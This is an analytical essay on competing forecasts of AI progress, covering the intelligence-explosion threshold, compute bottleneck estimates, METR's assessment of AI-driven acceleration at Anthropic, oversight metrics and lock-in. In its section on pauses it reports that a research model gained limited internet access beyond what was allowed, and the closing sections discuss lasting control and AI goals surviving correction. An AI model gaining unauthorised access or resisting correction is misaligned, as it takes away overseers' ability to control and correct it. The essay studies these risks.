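Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, met Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, in July 2025 at a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. With the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, both sides set out what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Carlini drafted.

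Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which both sides use to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently as well as the best humans at virtually everything, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* side accepted that AI would be a normal technology until roughly that point, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that things would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that early 2029 would look much like 2025. They thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on nearly all the standard tests of the time by 2027 or 2028, but would not be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

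On those terms, neither a record test score nor a botched flight booking favours either side. Several of the shared expectations are also about what is possible or unsurprising, so they rule out very little.

One reason for the overlap is that the *AI 2027* scenario requires only a few organisations to move fast. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answered with a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argued that the boldest users set the pace. More importantly, the *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so ten years of slow adoption in hospitals and factories would be compatible with it.

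Consciousness researchers have met a similar difficulty. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which describes an experiment from an adversarial collaboration, looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test side issues. The accounts of AI overlap on benchmarks and travel bookings, but they mainly disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research.

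A year later, part of the agreement had broken down. In November 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence in 2027. Both sides had also expected that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is direct evidence on this point, but the essay gave no number, so the two sides can still disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic or the modest acceleration they predicted.

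The authors ended by saying they were working together on metrics to tell their two futures apart in advance. These metrics would need a threshold for cases like this one.

### A feedback loop within three years

The argument became more testable in November 2026, when Kokotajlo discussed it with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he had thought. They said most of their disagreement was about a software intelligence explosion. As Erdil described it, better AI uses a fixed stock of computing power and data more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues until perhaps ten years of progress have happened in six months. He put the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

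If Erdil's probability of an explosion by late 2029 is 15% and Kokotajlo's is 55%, an explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo's view by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, and the absence of one would favour Erdil's by about 1.9. Neither result would be conclusive, but both would be far more informative than a benchmark score with a ratio of 1. The two would first have to agree on the wording, because Patel's written summary describes the disputed event as AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which is a different event with a deadline almost a year earlier.

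A dispute like this was harder to find in 2025 because the disputed event was further away. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were then between 2030 and 2035, outside the period the workshop was about. Once Kokotajlo came to think full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, his disagreement with people like Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, became one about the near future.

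The two also disagreed about how well AI systems far more capable than people would treat humans, and whether the good behaviour of most current systems is much evidence about how those systems would act. This disagreement matters more for the long run than the date does, but they named no observation that would settle it and set no deadline.

### Exceptions and moving dates

Narayanan has described the limits of his theory in different ways. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025) wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. In the joint essay two months later, they accepted that strong AGI arriving within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) told a conference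 of machine-learning researchers that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through AI improving itself.

A theory can reasonably have a limit. Newton's laws fail for objects moving close to the speed of light, and nobody considers this an excuse, because physicists can measure an object's speed without first checking whether Newton's predictions about it were wrong. Narayanan's exception is less clear. He described a discontinuity that makes AI's future effects look very different from its past effects. If we can recognise the discontinuity only by those effects, any failure of the framework can be counted as an exception. The November 2025 version was better, because people could in principle establish that strong AGI existed and was in use before looking at its economic effects.

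The word "discontinuity" is also a problem, because the AI Futures authors say their model contains none. They expect progress to be smooth but extremely steep. If Narayanan means a literal jump, everything in *AI 2027* could happen without triggering his exception, and his framework would be wrong. If very rapid progress also counts, he needs to say how rapid.

He does make one claim that goes beyond the exception, which is that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If a company fully automated AI research and most office jobs disappeared within two years, that claim would be false, whatever anyone called the milestone. In the joint essay, he and Kapoor also expected that for at least 50 years people would do many jobs better than the best AI. These predictions are much riskier than the core thesis, which they called "a very weak claim".

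Anyone who names an exception should also give its probability. If Narayanan gave the discontinuity a 5% chance in the next three years and Kokotajlo gave it 55%, its arrival would favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 11, and its absence would favour Narayanan's by a factor of about 2. If Narayanan gives no probability, the discontinuity won't count against him when it comes, and its absence will count only slightly in his favour.

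Similarly, a prediction can avoid refutation if its date keeps moving. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. In 2026 the *AI 2027* team moved their forecasts earlier again. Their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor had put the start of the self-improvement loop 2 to 10 years away, so the prediction as worded could not fail until the mid-2030s.

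But a forecaster who gives probabilities loses credibility with each postponement, as long as people keep the old forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance in the next three years and a rival gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the odds favoring the first forecaster over the rival are multiplied by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If both renew their forecasts for another three years and nothing happens again, the combined factor is 0.31, and after a third failure it is 0.17. A reader who began by thinking them equally likely to be right would then give the first forecaster about a 15% chance of being right.

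That penalty builds fairly slowly over nine years of false alarms. An explosion in the tenth year would favour the first forecaster by a factor of 5, which would more than reverse a single failure. Three failures followed by an explosion would give a combined ratio of about 0.86, so the reader would consider the two records almost equally good.

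## Measurements of AI progress and of reversibility

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI that improves AI software will set off a runaway acceleration. Much of the answer depends on whether the returns to research, r, are above or below 1. Most accounts of AI's future don't give numbers for their thresholds, but this threshold is exact, and researchers have begun to estimate which side of it r is on.

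### Why the threshold is 1

Software efficiency here means how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power. Since r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That factor is about 1.8 if r is 1.2, and about 2.4 if r is 0.8.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

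2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.2, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months. The doublings keep getting shorter, and the formula fits infinitely many of them into about nine years, though physical limits would end the process sooner. If r is 0.8, the second and third doublings take 14.3 and 17 months. AI still helps, but progress slows.

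The two cases look alike at first. After two years, efficiency has doubled 2.1 times in the first case and 1.9 times in the second. Companies also keep buying chips, which makes the cases even harder to tell apart. The second row of this table assumes that computing power doubles every year and that research speeds up in proportion.

| Months taken by the first three doublings | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
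|---|---|---|
| Fixed computing power | 12, 14.3, 17.0 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 |
| Computing power doubles yearly | 9.1, 6.9, 5.7 | 9.1, 5.4, 3.7 |

With more chips each year, progress accelerates at first whether r is above or below 1. At r = 0.8 the doubling time eventually levels off at three months, while at r = 1.2 it keeps shrinking. Observers therefore can't infer from accelerating AI progress that r is above 1 unless they separate out the effect of computing power.

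### Estimates from past progress

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort every nine, for example, r is 9/6, or 1.5.

The researchers measured efficiency by how much computing power AI needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months for image recognition, every 8 months for language models, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The cost of running language models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months for language models. It measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software was probably improving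 faster than effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

The conclusion depends on these choices. If effort doubled every seven months, a six-month doubling time for software would give an r of 1.17, but the eight-month figure for training would give 0.88. Measuring effort by the number of researchers also leaves out the computing power they used for experiments, which grew enormously over the same years. If bigger experiments produced some of the progress, extra researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the estimate implies. Forethought recognises this problem but expects ways around it, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

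Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either limits research progress. If labour and computing power start out equally important and AI multiplies research labour by a hundred, effective research grows about 35-fold at σ = 2.6, tenfold at σ = 1, and less than twofold at σ = 0.5. In the last case, a software explosion would almost certainly fizzle out.

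Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, then computing power and researchers are good substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, at 2.58. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. The largest models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

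The two versions give opposite answers about an explosion, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. The four companies also hire from the same pool and buy similar chips, so they provide few independent cases, much like the neighbouring towns in Conley and Kelly's work.

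Ho and Whitfill (2025) argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that better evidence would have to come from experiments. A company could, for instance, give randomly chosen research teams half or twice the usual computing power and record how much their algorithms improved. If teams with half the computing power made half the progress however many AI assistants they used, computing power would be a real bottleneck. A short trial might exaggerate the bottleneck, though, because teams that expected a permanent shortage would learn to design experiments that need less computing power.

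Even a reliable estimate for software would cover only one feedback loop. In 2026 the economists Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, with Forethought's Tom Davidson, modelled research fields that make each other more productive. In a simple version, AI does the research in two fields, software and chip design. Progress keeps accelerating if the two fields' returns add up to more than 1, so values of 0.8 and 0.3 would be enough together, although neither would be alone. But factories still have to make the new chips, so this combined loop would be slower than one that needs only software.

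### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation by a small team. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, data on computing and staffing, and test results for released and unreleased models.

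The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks how well models do on tasks with checkable answers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the confidence interval leaves out, especially at the lower end. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. This fits METR's warning that Anthropic's earlier progress was comparatively slow, which makes the later speed-up look larger.

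Including unreleased models affects the result. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each of these models by when most Anthropic employees could start using it. The evaluators relied on Anthropic's records and did not ask to try the models themselves.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means four fifths of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold on the main estimate, or 1.3-fold on the lower estimate that includes other companies. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR also thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

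Better training methods could be one of those factors. The research group Epoch AI found that three of the four capability measures it examined had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. A new method like this can speed up progress for a year or two without starting a feedback loop.

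METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But the table above shows that steady growth in computing power can also speed up progress once AI is doing much of the research. METR's finding is therefore evidence that AI has begun to contribute heavily to the research, but much weaker evidence that r is above 1.

The scale of the index is another difficulty. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Ten points near the top of a test may represent far more or far less ability than ten points near the bottom. On this view, "twice as fast" partly depends on the choice of scale. The problem would be smaller if METR could compare how long two companies took to cover the same range of scores, but there is no other company's progress to compare with the leader's.

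Readers also cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers move faster. METR chose its own methods, was free to state its overall conclusions, and takes no payment from AI companies for such work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Those are good reasons to believe it reported its judgement honestly. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different figure from the same records.

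### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training, and speeding up researchers speeds up only the software. Suppose software and computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four units while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before.

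Better software depends on experiments as well as researchers' labour, because ideas need testing. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the necessary increase in labour at roughly four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

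She notes that this is close to the twelvefold speed-up some Anthropic staff reported. The agreement isn't very reassuring, because the staff figures came from informal Slack polls and METR gave them little weight. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) had already found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its wording. It also noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

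Cotra's calculation is relevant to computing bottlenecks. If σ were 0.5 and labour and experiments started out equally important, extra labour could at most double the pace of software progress, not triple it as in Cotra's calculation. A confirmed doubling of overall progress because of AI would therefore be evidence against the tightest version of the bottleneck, unless AI had also greatly reduced the computing needed for each experiment.

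She warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Nobody has measured whether it compounds. In the table with growing computing power, the first doubling takes 9.1 months whether r is above or below the threshold, so observing it wouldn't help distinguish the two cases (the likelihood ratio is 1). The third doubling takes 5.7 months in one case and 3.7 in the other. Telling these apart would require a measurement much more precise than one whose result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

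Some parts of research may also resist automation longer than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider set of tests that METR published in November. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to study remains slow while coding takes almost no time, σ matters within labour too, and the remaining human work will limit the overall speed of research.

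### Google DeepMind's steadier record

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

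Heavy use of AI for coding may speed up progress only slightly. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. A project then takes 56% as long as before, so the researcher is 1.78 times as productive. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress speeds up by the square root of 1.78, or 1.33 times. If software provides half of all progress, the overall pace rises by only 17%, which a company could easily miss in a noisy index.

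A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to differ from the earlier statement, but he gave no rate, so the two may not conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress at its old pace. The situation may also have changed since the October figures. A chief executive's description of recent success is weaker evidence than a data series, even one the company collected itself.

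The two companies used different indexes, so their results can't be compared directly. But if both results are right, AI has doubled progress at one leading company and barely changed it at another that has similar tools. That would suggest the effect depends on how a company organises its research, which neither a formula for r nor a simple account of slow adoption would have predicted.

### Tracking research that AI does

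Regular reporting would make such comparisons easier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes measuring how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do, and how a company divides its computing power among uses. Anthropic published its own figures as a first snapshot and said it planned to give several outside evaluators access to its internal data.

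The share of research that AI performs helps date when the feedback loop could close. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. But the share would rise whether r was 0.8 or 1.2. Estimating r would also require companies to report how much their software had improved and how much computing power their AI researchers had used, preferably for the same months.

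Measures of oversight are the most relevant to reversal. An outsider would want to know how often people reject an agent's work, how long they take to notice a harmful action, and whether they can undo it. If the number of actions grew tenfold and reviewers checked only twice as many, the share checked would fall by four fifths, but a report that gave only the total number of reviews would show an increase.

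### Whether a lead grows

None of these measurements shows whether an outcome would last, so evidence about reversal has to come from other sources. In the two-state equation, permanence depends on the height of the ridge and the size of the disturbances, and r describes neither. People might still be able to change the world that a runaway acceleration produced, and even a slow spread of AI might gradually lead to a world that they couldn't change. Fast progress can, however, make correction harder by leaving less time for it.

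The lead between developers is one thing to measure, because MacAskill and others worry that a small lead could become a lasting one. In February 2026, the people grading *AI 2027* put the real lead at two months at most. If two companies start level and one then improves at twice the old pace while the other continues as before, the faster company will be 12 months ahead after a year, measured at the old rate of progress. So a difference like the one between METR's finding at Anthropic and Google DeepMind's steady index should become obvious fairly soon.

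If no gap opens, the likely explanations are that the measured acceleration is smaller than METR thinks, or that rivals are catching up by hiring staff, copying published methods and learning from each other's products. Such catching up would be evidence against stories in which the first company to automate its research takes everything. An outsider would have to compare models by when employees could first use them, because public releases may come months later. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

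Computing power may keep a leader ahead even when rivals copy its software. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is rough, but it suggests that access to the same model doesn't give everyone the same capabilities. Anthropic's proposed measure shows how one company divides its own chips. Claims about lock-in depend more on the share of computing power each company or country holds and how quickly others could build or buy as much, because a large share that competitors could match within two years would be a poor basis for permanent control.

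### Pauses, limits and triggers

Developers have shown that they can briefly pause training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed without live internet access, and the company can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

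The pause shows that people at one company still had control over their systems and were willing to give up some time. It provides little evidence about whether they could hold back for long under competition. Eleven days is about a fifth of a two-month lead, while a six-month pause would be three times as long as that lead. Every account of AI's future allows for a brief pause after an accident, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence between any two accounts is close to 1. If a company stayed paused for longer than its lead, or persuaded its rivals to stop too, that would be much better evidence against the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition prevents restraint.

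OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies each promise in advance not to pass a certain level of capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one possible measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Loss has a consistent unit, unlike many test scores, and companies can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a limit on loss while its models became much more capable.

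Anthropic's existing written trigger shows how hard such rules are to apply. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

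Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Estimates of the multiple range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a rule that applies at 2 leaves the company a great deal of discretion about when to act on it.

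The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. METR's figures cover October 2025 to October 2026, nearly all of it before the call, so the doubled pace doesn't prove that even worried leaders give in to competition. The pace over the following year will be a fairer test.

### Results that would separate the accounts

Several results that could arrive by 2030 would favour one account of AI's future over another.

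| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Software doublings keep getting shorter with computing power held level | Kokotajlo and colleagues on a fast takeoff |
| AI does most AI research, yet jobs and institutions change over decades | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| A two-month lead grows to a year and continues to widen | MacAskill on small leads becoming lasting power |
| Leading companies stay level, but governments respond less and less to citizens | Kulveit and colleagues |
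| Collective networks fail wherever centralised AI came first and thrive where it came second | Williams on the order of arrival |
| A record test score, or a pause of a few weeks | None of them |

Most of these results would be more informative if they occurred than if they didn't. Suppose a reader thinks a widening lead has a 40% chance if early leads reinforce themselves and a 5% chance if rivals can always catch up. Seeing the lead widen would multiply the odds of the first view by 8. If the lead stayed at two months, the odds would fall by only about a third, because supporters of the first view could still expect the decisive advantage to come later.

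The table has no row for *AGI and Lock-in* or for Weak Attractors, because both concern far longer periods. If r reached 2 by 2030, the first ultra-stable institution would come sooner according to *AGI and Lock-in*, but its eventual fate would be the same according to Weak Attractors. Researchers could try to change the goals of AI systems trained by earlier AI systems, and record whether the old goals came back after several generations. If the goals drifted on their own, long-lasting control would be harder than *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. If the goals survived every attempt at correction, people would have found a form of persistence that they might not be able to undo.
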